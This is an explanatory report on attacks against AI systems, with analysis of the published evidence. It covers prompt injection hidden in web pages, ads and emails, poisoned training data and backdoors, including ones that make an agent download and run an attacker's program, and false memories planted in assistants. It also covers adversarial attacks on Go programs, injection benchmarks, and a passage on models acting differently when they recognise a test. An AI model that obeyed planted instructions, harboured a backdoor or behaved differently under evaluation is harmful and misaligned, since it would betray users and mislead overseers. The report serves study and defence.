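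Many of the real attacks were pranks, such as hidden text telling AI assistants to change their tone. Others promoted a business or tried to keep AI agents away. A few aimed to steal data or delete files, but these were crude and looked like experiments. The number of malicious attacks grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't give the starting number, so the increase could represent only a few pages. The search also left out most social media and would miss attacks with unusual wording.

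In December 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a clearer case of criminal intent, a scam advertisement for "military glasses" that contained hidden instructions for AI reviewers to approve it. The page had 24 such attempts, some in invisible type and some that appeared only after the page had loaded. Unit 42 concludes that attackers are actively using the technique, but it knows of no confirmed case in which an attempt got an advertisement past a deployed AI reviewer.

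Its report also opens by telling AI agents not to follow the commands it quotes. This warning is sensible, but a filter that blocked all web page text giving instructions to AI models would block it too.

Some attackers try to get AI agents to pay them. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a fake page for a software library, found by the security company Zscaler, that told agents to buy a $3 key. When Zscaler tested the page on 26 models, four paid. The page was a real attack, but the test doesn't show whether anyone's agent paid outside it. SC Media adds that Zscaler traced the operator to ten collections of code behind similar sites, which asked for small payments to settle copyright disputes or download market reports. A second campaign tried to make AI models treat a fake copy of the finance site DeBank as genuine, but it failed.

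Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* (July 2026) found criminals on closed forums selling programs that generate emails, PDFs, web pages and calendar invitations with hidden instructions. Prices start at about $150 a month. The invitations may be the most troublesome, because some calendars add them automatically and an assistant may read them before the user accepts. Proofpoint had not yet seen large-scale use, and suspects that criminals have little reason to switch while tricking people still works so well.

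## Can a system be deceived through what it learns or looks up?

Poisoning puts false material in the text a model learns from, the documents it looks up, or the notes an assistant keeps about its user. Because the material stays there, it can do harm for much longer than an instruction hidden in an email, which usually has no effect once the email is no longer in the model's input.

| Where the false material goes | Who can put it there | How long it lasts | How someone might notice |
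|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Anyone whose web pages a developer collects, or a contractor who writes training examples | For the life of the model, unless later training weakens the effect | By searching the data, or by chance |
| Documents looked up to answer a question | Anyone who can publish a web page or add to a company's files | Until someone removes the document or other pages outrank it | By opening the sources behind the answer |
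| An assistant's stored memory | Anyone whose email, web page or link gets the assistant to save a note | Until someone deletes the note | By reading through the saved memories |

### Backdoors

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public web. In post-training, it learns from a much smaller and usually private set of examples to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. An outsider can add to the pretraining data by posting text online.

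Most research on poisoned training data is about backdoors. A backdoored model behaves normally until it encounters a trigger, such as a rare phrase, and then does what the attacker wants. For example, a model might summarise contracts accurately, but leave out the penalty clause whenever a contract contains a certain phrase. The developer's tests almost certainly don't include that phrase, so the model passes them.

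An attacker can plant a backdoor during post-training with very few examples. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a training set of 24,500 examples, 4,500 of which taught models to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of those refusals (2%) was enough to make a model comply more than 90% of the time when a harmful request contained the trigger, though it almost never complied without the trigger.

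### The 250-document study

Earlier research on pretraining assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the data, often 0.1%. That would make larger models harder to poison, because they learn from more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

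The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, a model's adjustable settings. Each model normally got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. To teach the models to produce gibberish after the trigger, the researchers mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each containing some ordinary text, the trigger and a stretch of random gibberish. They trained 72 models in total, including repeats and some variation in the amount of clean text.

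With 250 documents, the attack worked at every size. With 100, it didn't work at all. To see how far this is from the old assumption, let $D$ be the number of training tokens and $s$ the share that the attacker has to control. The poisoned documents had an average of 1,680 tokens, so the attacker would need

$$N=\frac{sD}{1680}$$

documents. If $s$ is 0.1%, that comes to about 7,100 documents for the smallest model and 155,000 for the largest. In the experiment, 250 were enough for both, and for the largest model they made up only 0.00016% of the training text.

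Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which may make up for the extra clean text. They found the same pattern in post-training, where increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to an attack on an 8-billion-parameter model.

"Near-constant" is a reasonable description of the number of poisoned documents needed, but the experiment can't rule out slow growth with model size. If the number had doubled from 120 to 240 between the smallest and largest models, 100 documents would still have failed at every size and 250 would still have succeeded. The backdoors did appear at similar points in training at all sizes, which is evidence against much growth.

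Leading commercial models are much larger than 13 billion parameters, and nobody knows whether 250 documents would be enough for them. The researchers also added the documents directly to the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past any filtering by the developer. They chose gibberish, a fairly harmless result, because they could measure it without post-training. They therefore did not find out whether the backdoor would survive post-training or whether a more dangerous behaviour would take more documents. In a related test, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

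### Follow-ups from 2026

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then used clean post-training to turn each model into an agent that types commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. The attacker could replace that program at any time without changing the model again.

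The backdoor survived. When poisoned text made up 0.1% of the pretraining data, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of test prompts for the largest model, which had 4 billion parameters. But the researchers ran each prompt 32 times and counted it as a success if the agent issued the malicious command even once. If $p$ is the chance of success on one try and every prompt is equally vulnerable, then

$$1-(1-p)^{32}=0.927\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx 0.08$$

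If some prompts are more vulnerable than others, the attack's average success rate on a single try must be higher than this. Still, 92.7% does not mean that the agent misbehaves nine times out of ten. An attacker whose trigger comes up often may need only one success, so the measure is a sensible way to estimate the danger over many uses.

The trigger in that test was any file path containing a particular company's name. The company's employees would set it off in their normal work, so the attacker wouldn't have to plant anything after training. A trigger made of a string of rare punctuation marks worked much less well, at 10.5%. On ordinary benchmarks, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% after pretraining and the clean one 58.3%, so ability tests would not have revealed the backdoor.

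The poisoned text also looked ordinary. Some of it imitated conversations in which an assistant ran the command, but documents that described the rule in prose, as if it were a routine technical detail, generally worked better. A developer who filtered out suspicious conversations would have missed these documents.

At 0.1%, the attacker has to supply 100 million tokens, roughly 240 times as much as in the 250-document study. The attack on the largest model still worked some of the time at 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in those 250 documents. That makes the earlier result more worrying. But Hu and colleagues trained all their models on the same 100 billion tokens, so they didn't test whether the amount needed stays constant as the training data grows.

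They also found that larger models were more vulnerable, with success rates rising from 13.1% to 51.9% and 92.7% as size increased. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports the opposite trend for false opinions posted in public web discussions to make a model favour one name over another. After post-training, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. This may be because a general preference affects many ordinary answers, so post-training can correct it, whereas clean examples rarely contain a backdoor's trigger. Nobody has tested that explanation directly, and all these models are small.

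### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Companies often buy models that someone else has trained, and it would help to be able to test them for backdoors. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that in some cases no practical test can detect a backdoor.

In one hypothetical case, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company builds in a backdoor that lets it get any application approved by slightly changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount. It could then sell this service to applicants. Because the dishonest supplier controls the whole training process, it is in a much stronger position than an attacker who posts poisoned web pages.

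One of their constructions uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. In simplified form, the company takes an honest model $h$, which answers +1 for "approve" and −1 for "refuse", and delivers this instead:

$$\tilde h(x)=\begin{cases}-h(x) & \text{if } x \text{ contains a valid signature}\\ h(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The signature fits into minor details of the application. Someone who can only submit applications and look at the answers would have to forge a signature to find even one case where the two models disagree. The method works with any model and assumes only that signatures are hard to forge. But a person who examined the model's internals might find the part that checks signatures.

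The researchers also proved a stronger result, in which the bank sees everything, including the training data and all the model's settings. The company runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that the method uses. For every efficient test $A$, where an output of 1 means "backdoored",

$$\big|\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[A(h)=1]\big|\le \mathrm{negl}(n)$$

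Here $n$ measures the size of the problem, and $\mathrm{negl}(n)$ shrinks faster than one divided by any fixed power of $n$. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of $n$. Any such test will therefore return "backdoored" almost exactly as often for an honest model as for a backdoored one.

This proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient program to solve. Cryptographers rely on similar assumptions, but nobody has proved them. The proof also covers only two simple kinds of model, one based on random Fourier features and the other a network with a single hidden layer. It does not show that anyone can hide a backdoor this well in a modern language model, but it is a good reason not to treat a clean inspection as proof of safety.

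Undetectable backdoors also limit what a buyer can learn about a classifier's robustness. If a training method produced perfectly robust classifiers and someone could plant an undetectable backdoor in them, the backdoored classifiers would pass every efficient test of robustness, even though every input would have an adversarial example. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest checking the training process instead. The bank could supply the random numbers and require a proof that the company ran the agreed method. That could work if the company only provides computing power, but it is much harder if the company also decides how to train the model.

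An attacker who can only poison data has a harder time keeping the trigger secret. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels on its training examples. If $m$ labelled examples are enough to teach the model which inputs are triggers, a defender with $m$ such examples can run the same training and get a model that recognises triggers just as well. The attacker therefore can't use examples to plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn from them.

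But the defender needs full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used. Someone who only suspects a backdoor has no examples of its trigger, and Kaneko points out that reconstructing the rule is a different problem from detecting a backdoor. The proof also doesn't obviously cover documents that describe the rule in prose, which worked best for Hu and colleagues.

### False pages and search answers

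Many chatbots search the web before they answer. The search picks out a few pages that seem relevant, and the model uses them to write its answer. This is called retrieval. An attacker can use it to spread a false claim without influencing any training, as long as the search finds the attacker's page and the model repeats the claim.

In February 2026, Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, spent 20 minutes writing a page on his own website that named him the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists, citing a championship that doesn't exist. Within a day, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the AI summaries in Google Search were repeating the claim, but Anthropic's Claude was not, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026).

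Germain had almost no competition. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Google's data on searches for the topic is a flat line, which makes it easy for one page to dominate. Doing the same for "best mortgage" would be much harder, because thousands of established pages compete. But little is written about many small companies, new products and private individuals, so a single false page about one of them might be enough to deceive a system.

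The trick also didn't depend on a hidden command, so a filter that looks for prompt injections would not have caught it. A reader who opened the source could have seen that Germain had supplied the only evidence for his own title.

*Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled experiment on what can happen after an agent finds a false document. The researchers built an imaginary programmer's workspace and asked coding agents to add a standard algorithm to a project. One of the reference files stated that the project needed a particular old version of a software library, a version with known security flaws. The agents did not load this file automatically, so they had to decide whether to read it.

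Claude Haiku 4.5 installed the flawed version in all ten runs, Claude Opus 4.7 in nine and GPT-5.5 in eight. In its one refusal, Opus recognised the version as unsafe. GPT-5.2 never installed it, but it treated the requirement as legitimate and didn't spot the problem. In one example, it copied the requirement into the project's main instruction file and left the installation to the user.

Eight successes in ten runs are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The researchers also put the file in the workspace themselves, so the experiment measures how agents use a false document, not how hard it is to plant one.

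### False memories

Some assistants save notes about their users, such as a preferred airline or a doctor's name, and use them in later conversations. If an outsider adds a false note, the assistant may treat it as something the user said. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) explains that agents retrieve these notes without checking where they came from.

In July 2026, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, tested whether one email could do this. The attacker can't see how the agent reacts and gets no second try. To count as a success, the email has to make the agent save the false note, the agent's reply must not reveal this, and the note has to change what the agent does in a later session. Over $N$ test cases, the success rate is

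$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\,H_i\,E_i$$

where $S_i$, $H_i$ and $E_i$ are each 1 if the note was saved, hidden and effective in case $i$, and 0 otherwise. One failure makes the whole product zero.

The researchers trained a language model to write such emails by letting it practise on their own copy of an agent, then tested it on 56 new cases. When the agent was checking the inbox on a schedule, with no user present, the attack succeeded in 87.5% of cases against OpenClaw, a personal agent, running GPT-5.4, and in 71.4% against Anthropic's agent software running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rates were lower, at 75.0% and 48.2%, when a user had asked the agent to go through the mail.

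An attack is easier to notice when the agent says more about what it is doing. With a user present, the model MiniMax-M2.5 saved the false note in 98.2% of cases, but its output revealed this so often that only 21.4% of the attempts stayed hidden. Zhang and colleagues conclude that as agents get better at working quietly, users may have less chance of noticing such an attack.

In early trials, Gadgil and colleagues found it difficult to get coding agents to overwrite their own memory files using outside content, and they didn't pursue it further. Simple attacks also failed for Zhang and colleagues, whose five handwritten methods had no complete successes against GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6. The studies' overall findings may also differ because they targeted different kinds of files, and coding agents may protect their main instruction files more carefully than their notes about a user. Together,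 the studies suggest that casual attempts usually fail against good models, but that an attacker who can practise on a copy has a good chance of success.

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 saved false memories planted through documents and web pages up to 99.8% of the time. That figure measures only whether the memory was saved, which is the first step of a successful attack. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* reports an average attack success rate of about 50% across two agents, with attacks succeeding more often against agents that read and write memory more freely.

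An agent may recognise a false instruction in its memory and still leave it there. Gadgil and colleagues planted a rule telling agents to recommend a certain credit card whenever the user asked about money. Opus 4.7 never followed it, and in one example it told the user that the rule looked like an injection and offered to delete it. But the rule was still in the file at the end of nine out of ten three-session series. Leaving the decision to the user is reasonable, since an agent that freely deletes its user's instructions would cause other problems. However, the user may ignore the warning and later switch to a weaker model that obeys the rule.

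A false instruction can also leave traces that make it more convincing. Another planted rule was for agents to add code that reads and prints the user's private login key. Haiku 4.5 added the code in six of ten first attempts, and in all ten attempts on a similar later task. By then, the project contained a file with the same code from the earlier session, which made the instruction look like normal practice.

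### Links that plant recommendations

Businesses are already trying to plant favourable claims about themselves in AI assistants' memories. Microsoft (2026) studied web links that open an assistant with a prompt already filled in, often behind a button labelled "Summarize with AI". Some of these prompts asked for a summary and also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in links emailed to people. All were real businesses, including some in health and finance and one that sells security products. Free software for making such buttons is available online.

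Training a model to ignore commands in outside content doesn't help against these links, because clicking the button sends the company's text as the user's own message.

Microsoft counted attempts but doesn't report how many changed an assistant's memory. The results varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. Its count also leaves out links that people came across only on websites, so it may understate how common the practice is.

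Most assistants let users view and delete their saved memories, and Microsoft recommends doing this regularly. Users may easily spot the more extreme inserted memories, since some companies added whole paragraphs of advertising. A short note that a certain website is a good source on health is harder to spot, because it looks like something the user might have asked the assistant to remember.

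## Are more capable systems harder to fool?

The attacks described so far show no clear pattern in whether more capable systems are harder to fool, even though such systems should be better at noticing that something is wrong. GPT-4o was easier to mislead with a written sign than a smaller model was. Larger models were more vulnerable to one kind of backdoor but kept less of the effect of planted opinions. The board game Go allows a cleaner test, because the best programs play far better than any person and every game has a clear winner.

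### A weak player that beats a superhuman program

Two Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, each trying to control more of the board. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, a free program that learned by playing against itself, uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning. It then searches through ways the game might continue. At 4,096 search steps per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

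In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat the Go program KataGo. The attacker played against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with weak early versions and moving on to stronger ones. It could query the network to predict KataGo's replies but couldn't see the network's weights. Because KataGo was its only opponent, the attacker learned whatever moves beat KataGo, whether or not they were good Go.

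A Go game ends when both players pass, and the attacker first learned to exploit this. It got KataGo, playing without search, to pass while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules in use, and won 99.9% of games. After the researchers gave KataGo a fixed rule against passing too early, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

Researchers trained a new attacker against a patched version of the Go program KataGo, and it found a deeper weakness. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones around a small group of the attacker's own, then surrounds the ring and captures all of it at once. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attacker also beat KataGo without the patch, winning 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move. More search helped KataGo, but the attacker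 still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million steps per move, which takes over an hour on a powerful home computer.

The attacker loses at Go to human amateurs. KataGo's strength against normal opponents is therefore a poor guide to how it plays in the worst position an opponent can steer it into.

People could copy the trick because it is a plan rather than a memorised sequence of moves. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then played without computer help against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won more than 90% of the games, and won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other people have since used the plan against several other leading programs. Without retraining, the attacking program did much worse against other opponents, winning 6.1% of games against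 Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, because it was still predicting KataGo's replies, while a person could adapt the plan.

### New defences and new attacks

Beginning in December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of the program's training games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the updated program, even when the program used little search. The researchers then trained the attacker further, using about half as much computing as in its original training, and it won 47% of games when the program used 4,096 search steps.

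Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo that had more than twice as much of this training. They also built two defences of their own. One alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer, in case the older design was causing the weakness.

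| Defence | Against attacks it had already met, or the original attack | Against new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions | Never lost to the original attacker | Lost 56% of games at 65,536 search steps |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Lost a few percent of games | Lost 42% at 65,536 steps |
| Vision transformer | Lost 2.5% to the original attacker | Lost 78% at 65,536 steps |

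All the new attackers in the table used rings, but with different shapes. To a person the differences are minor, and a novice can easily learn to defend against all of them. The networks seem to have learned to handle particular rings without learning the general idea. Another new attacker, which did not use rings, got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason in a position where the rules then stopped KataGo from recapturing. It won 91% of games at 512 search steps.

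The defences did increase the computing needed for attacks. After the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained a new attacker that won 81% of games at 512 search steps but only 4% at 4,096. Training it still took less than 5% as much computing as training the defended program. The researchers think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, but finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them.

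Researchers suspect that self-play leaves capable programs vulnerable. A program that practises only against itself faces an opponent with the same blind spots, so the opponent never exploits the mistakes they cause.

The strongest version of KataGo in these tests dates from May 2024, so the exact win rates are out of date. But a robust Go system should have been relatively easy to build, since an attacker can only make legal moves and the defenders knew which weakness to fix. KataGo shows that great ability doesn't guarantee robustness, though one example can't establish how common the problem is. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

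### A competition to fool 13 language models

A large public competition provides more direct evidence about language models. The security company Gray Swan AI ran it with several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and that 8,648 attempts succeeded.

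In each scenario, an agent was partway through a task for its user, and the participant wrote the text of one email, file or web page that the agent would read. In most scenarios, the attack succeeded only if the agent took a particular harmful action and left no sign of it in its reply to the user. For example, an agent checking for urgent email had to mark a message about an important deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Software checked the action, and a language model judged the reply.

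Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers left out four scenarios from a trial round, leaving 37. Participants succeeded at least once in all 37 against Gemini 2.5 Pro and in 13 against Opus 4.5.

Dziemian and colleagues compared these rates with the models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. More capable models were slightly harder to fool, with a correlation of −0.31, so capability would account for about 10% of the variation in success rates. Thirteen models are too few to establish even this link, since the data are consistent with correlations from −0.74 (a strong link) to 0.29 (a weak one in the opposite direction).

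The link between capability and resistance to attack is weak, partly because similarly capable models can differ in how often they are fooled. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, both score around 85% on the science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. Within Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family, attacks succeeded less often on the more capable models, with rates of 0.5% for Opus, 1.0% for Sonnet and 1.3% for Haiku. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its raw ability. The data fit that conclusion, but with so few models from each company, it is hard to separate the effects of family and training from those of ability.

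The researchers also reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the more vulnerable models, worked on Opus 4.5. A robust model seems to resist the simpler tricks but remain vulnerable to a smaller number that work on almost any model. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks, which presented the agent's situation as a simulation, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

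### What the competition's attackers could see

Participants knew more than most real attackers would. They could read the whole conversation up to the point of attack, and they knew exactly which action the agent had to take. Someone emailing a stranger's assistant would have to guess most of this. The organisers also turned off the filters that some companies put around their models and, for most models, the step-by-step reasoning that normally comes before an answer.

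For these reasons, Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single attack, but that claim is too strong. The rates are averages over participants of very different skill, and successes kept accumulating at a roughly steady pace throughout the competition. An expert with a good template could do much better than the average. The agents also had only one turn to respond, so the competition didn't test attacks that build up over several steps.

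The success rate also depends on the denominator. Participants could try an attack and see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. The published rates divide successes by all attempts, which gives 3.2% overall. Dividing by the 67,634 submissions instead gives 12.8%. Both rates are valid, but the lower one counts many attempts that were experiments.

Anthropic, whose models did best, proposed the competition and commented on its design. The organisers hid the models' names and listed them in a different order for each participant, so favouritism by the attackers can't explain the result. The choice of scenarios could still have helped some companies' models more than others.

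### Newer models and repeated tries

Gray Swan and its partners have since built a benchmark from 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks that worked on several models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, gives the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 tries:

| Model | Success within 15 tries |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
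| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

A single try succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, so one try against Sol was more likely to work than fifteen against Opus 5. Sol was hardly more robust than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, which shows that a newer and more capable model isn't necessarily much harder to fool.

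Anthropic ran this comparison itself. It tested its own models without extra safeguards and its competitors' models through their public services, which may include safeguards. Any difference in safeguards would therefore have favoured the competitors.

Anthropic has since released several models, and in September it described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust yet on this benchmark. Other companies have also released newer models, so the GPT figures are for an older generation.

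If every try had the same independent chance $p$ of success, the formula used earlier for backdoors, $1-(1-p)^k$, would give 3.0% for Opus 5 and 37.6% for Sol over $k=15$ tries. The measured values, 2.0% and 20.0%, are lower because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, and repeated tries mostly produce more successes in the same weak scenarios. Suppose each try against Sol worked 15.5% of the time in one scenario out of five and never worked in the rest. The average success rate for one try would still be 3.1%, but the chance of success within 15 tries would be only 18.4%, close to the measured value.

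For an attacker with one target, success therefore depends less on the number of tries than on whether the target has a weak spot. But an attacker who sends the same email to 10,000 assistants would succeed about 20 times at a rate of 0.2% per try, however the weak spots are distributed. Real senders would know less than the benchmark's attackers, so their success rate would probably be lower.

The formula also assumes that attackers don't learn from their failures. If they do, their chances may rise much faster. VentureBeat cites a test of the older GPT-5.2 by the company Promptfoo, in which jailbreaks succeeded 4.3% of the time at first and 78.5% of the time over several turns of conversation. With independent tries at the initial rate, an attacker would need about 35 to have a 78.5% chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers who plant text in an email have less opportunity to learn,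 because they often can't see the system's replies as a jailbreaker can.

### Coding, screen control and browsing

An agent's robustness can depend heavily on what it is doing. In the Gray Swan competition, attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time on agents using tools such as email, 3.1% on agents controlling a screen with a mouse and keyboard, and 2.5% on coding agents. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that their coding scenarios, built from real coding sessions, were closer to what the models had seen in safety training. Screen control was by far Gemini 2.5 Pro's weakest area, with 16.2% of attacks succeeding.

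Anthropic also tested its models against attackers who refine their methods as they go. These are the shares of attempts that succeeded when the models reasoned before acting and had no extra safeguards:

| Model | Coding | Screen control | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |
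| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |

The columns aren't comparable with one another, so comparing models within a column is more informative. An automated attacker had 200 tries at each coding and screen-control scenario, while the browser test used professional testers' attacks, with ten tries per scenario.

Mythos 5 is more capable than Sonnet 5 and was less than half as vulnerable on the Gray Swan benchmark, but it was about 32 times as vulnerable in the browser test. Anthropic doesn't explain why in its discussion of the test. A buyer who looked only at the benchmark would have chosen the more vulnerable model for browsing without safeguards. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5, it reported a record result on a Gray Swan benchmark but found the model broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 in its wider tests of attacks on agents. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, none of the browser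 attacks worked on Mythos 5, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5.

In the screen-control test, all of the roughly 15 successful attacks on Opus 5 came from one of the 14 scenarios, where about one try in 13 worked. If every try had an independent 0.54% chance of success, 200 tries per scenario would produce at least one success in about nine scenarios. The 0.54% average would be badly misleading for anyone using the agent in a situation like the one where the attacks worked.

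Giving a model time to reason has had inconsistent results, even though extra search helped KataGo. Reasoning reduced the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8 from 17.4% to 7.0% in coding but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser. It made Sonnet 5 considerably safer at screen control and made little difference to Opus 5 in any setting.

### Better models or easier tests?

Attack success rates fell sharply from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 in every column, including the browser test, whose environments Anthropic kept out of training. Something in the newer model's training evidently works against these kinds of attacks. An optimist could reasonably conclude that developers are gradually solving the problem, even if general ability alone doesn't solve it.

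But the attacks in a fixed benchmark become dated as new models are released. Gray Swan's benchmark dates from early 2026, months before Opus 5. Developers can also train on similar attacks, especially since the organisers of the first competition gave companies the successful attacks on their own models. Anthropic warns that fixed tests can give "a false sense of security". For example, anyone who had tested the May 2023 version of KataGo only against the original attacker would have concluded that the ring problem was solved, but a retrained attacker soon started winning nearly half its games.

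Anthropic's coding test has some of the same weakness, although its attacker is adaptive. The attacker practised on an earlier set of models and then applied what it had learned to the new ones, so part of the improvement may come from Opus 5 being different from those earlier models. The screen-control attacker practised directly on the test scenarios, which makes the fall from 7.14% to 0.54% there more convincing, but that test covers only 14 scenarios and one attack tool.

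A model might also behave more carefully because it recognises a test. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which share an underlying model, in November 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In a general audit of Mythos 5.2's behaviour, examiners who looked at the model's internal workings found signs in 43% of transcripts that awareness of being tested had influenced a choice, compared with 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little idea of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

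That audit didn't measure prompt injection, so it can't show that the injection scores are too good. The effect could be harmless here. If a model becomes cautious because an email looks like a planted test, it should be just as cautious when a real attacker sends a similar one. The risk is that it will be less cautious when an attack looks nothing like a test.

Both explanations are probably partly right. Training has made the newest models much harder to fool with known kinds of attack, but there is less evidence that they resist new kinds. Tseng and colleagues measured how much computing it took to find a new winning attack on each defended Go program, which is more informative than the win rate of an old attack. A similar measure for language models would be how long a skilled team needs to break the newest version. Anthropic has previously paid outsiders to attack its latest model directly,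 but it was still setting up that programme for Opus 5 when it published the model's results.

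## Why do defences that pass their tests fail against determined attackers?

Developers usually test a defence with attacks that already existed when they built it. A real attacker comes later, may know how the defence works, and can keep changing the attack until one version succeeds. An adaptive attack is one that someone designs and refines against a particular defence. Defences that block nearly every attack on a fixed list often block few adaptive ones. For example, training KataGo on ring positions stopped the original attacker but not a retrained one.

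The defences here act on the model or on the text it reads, unlike safeguards in the ordinary software around it.

### Four kinds of defence

Some defences change the prompt but not the model. The easiest is to mark the untrusted text. In Spotlighting, a program puts markers around outside content and tells the model to treat everything between them as data. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside content, so that the model reads the request last.

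Developers can also train the model to resist attacks by planting malicious instructions in sample documents and rewarding the model for continuing the user's task. One such defence, MetaSecAlign, trains the model on pairs of responses, one that follows the user's instructions and one that follows the attacker's, so that it learns to prefer the first.

A detector is a separate, usually much smaller model that estimates how likely it is that text entering or leaving the system contains an attack. If the estimate is too high, the system blocks the text. Developers train detectors on ordinary text and known attacks, and can add one to a product without changing the main model.

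Hidden checks rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the document under test. If the model fails to repeat the key, something in the document has probably diverted it. MELON runs an agent twice, replacing the user's request in the second run with a harmless request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from the document rather than the user's request.

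### Twelve defences against adaptive attacks

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defences of these four kinds, some against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection. They searched for successful attacks in four ways. The first followed gradients, as attacks on image classifiers do. The second used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model, strengthening whatever behaviour earned a reward. The third kept a pool of candidate texts and had a language model rewrite the promising ones, for up to 800 tries per scenario. The fourth was an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. For each defence, the researchers chose the methods they thought most likely to work.

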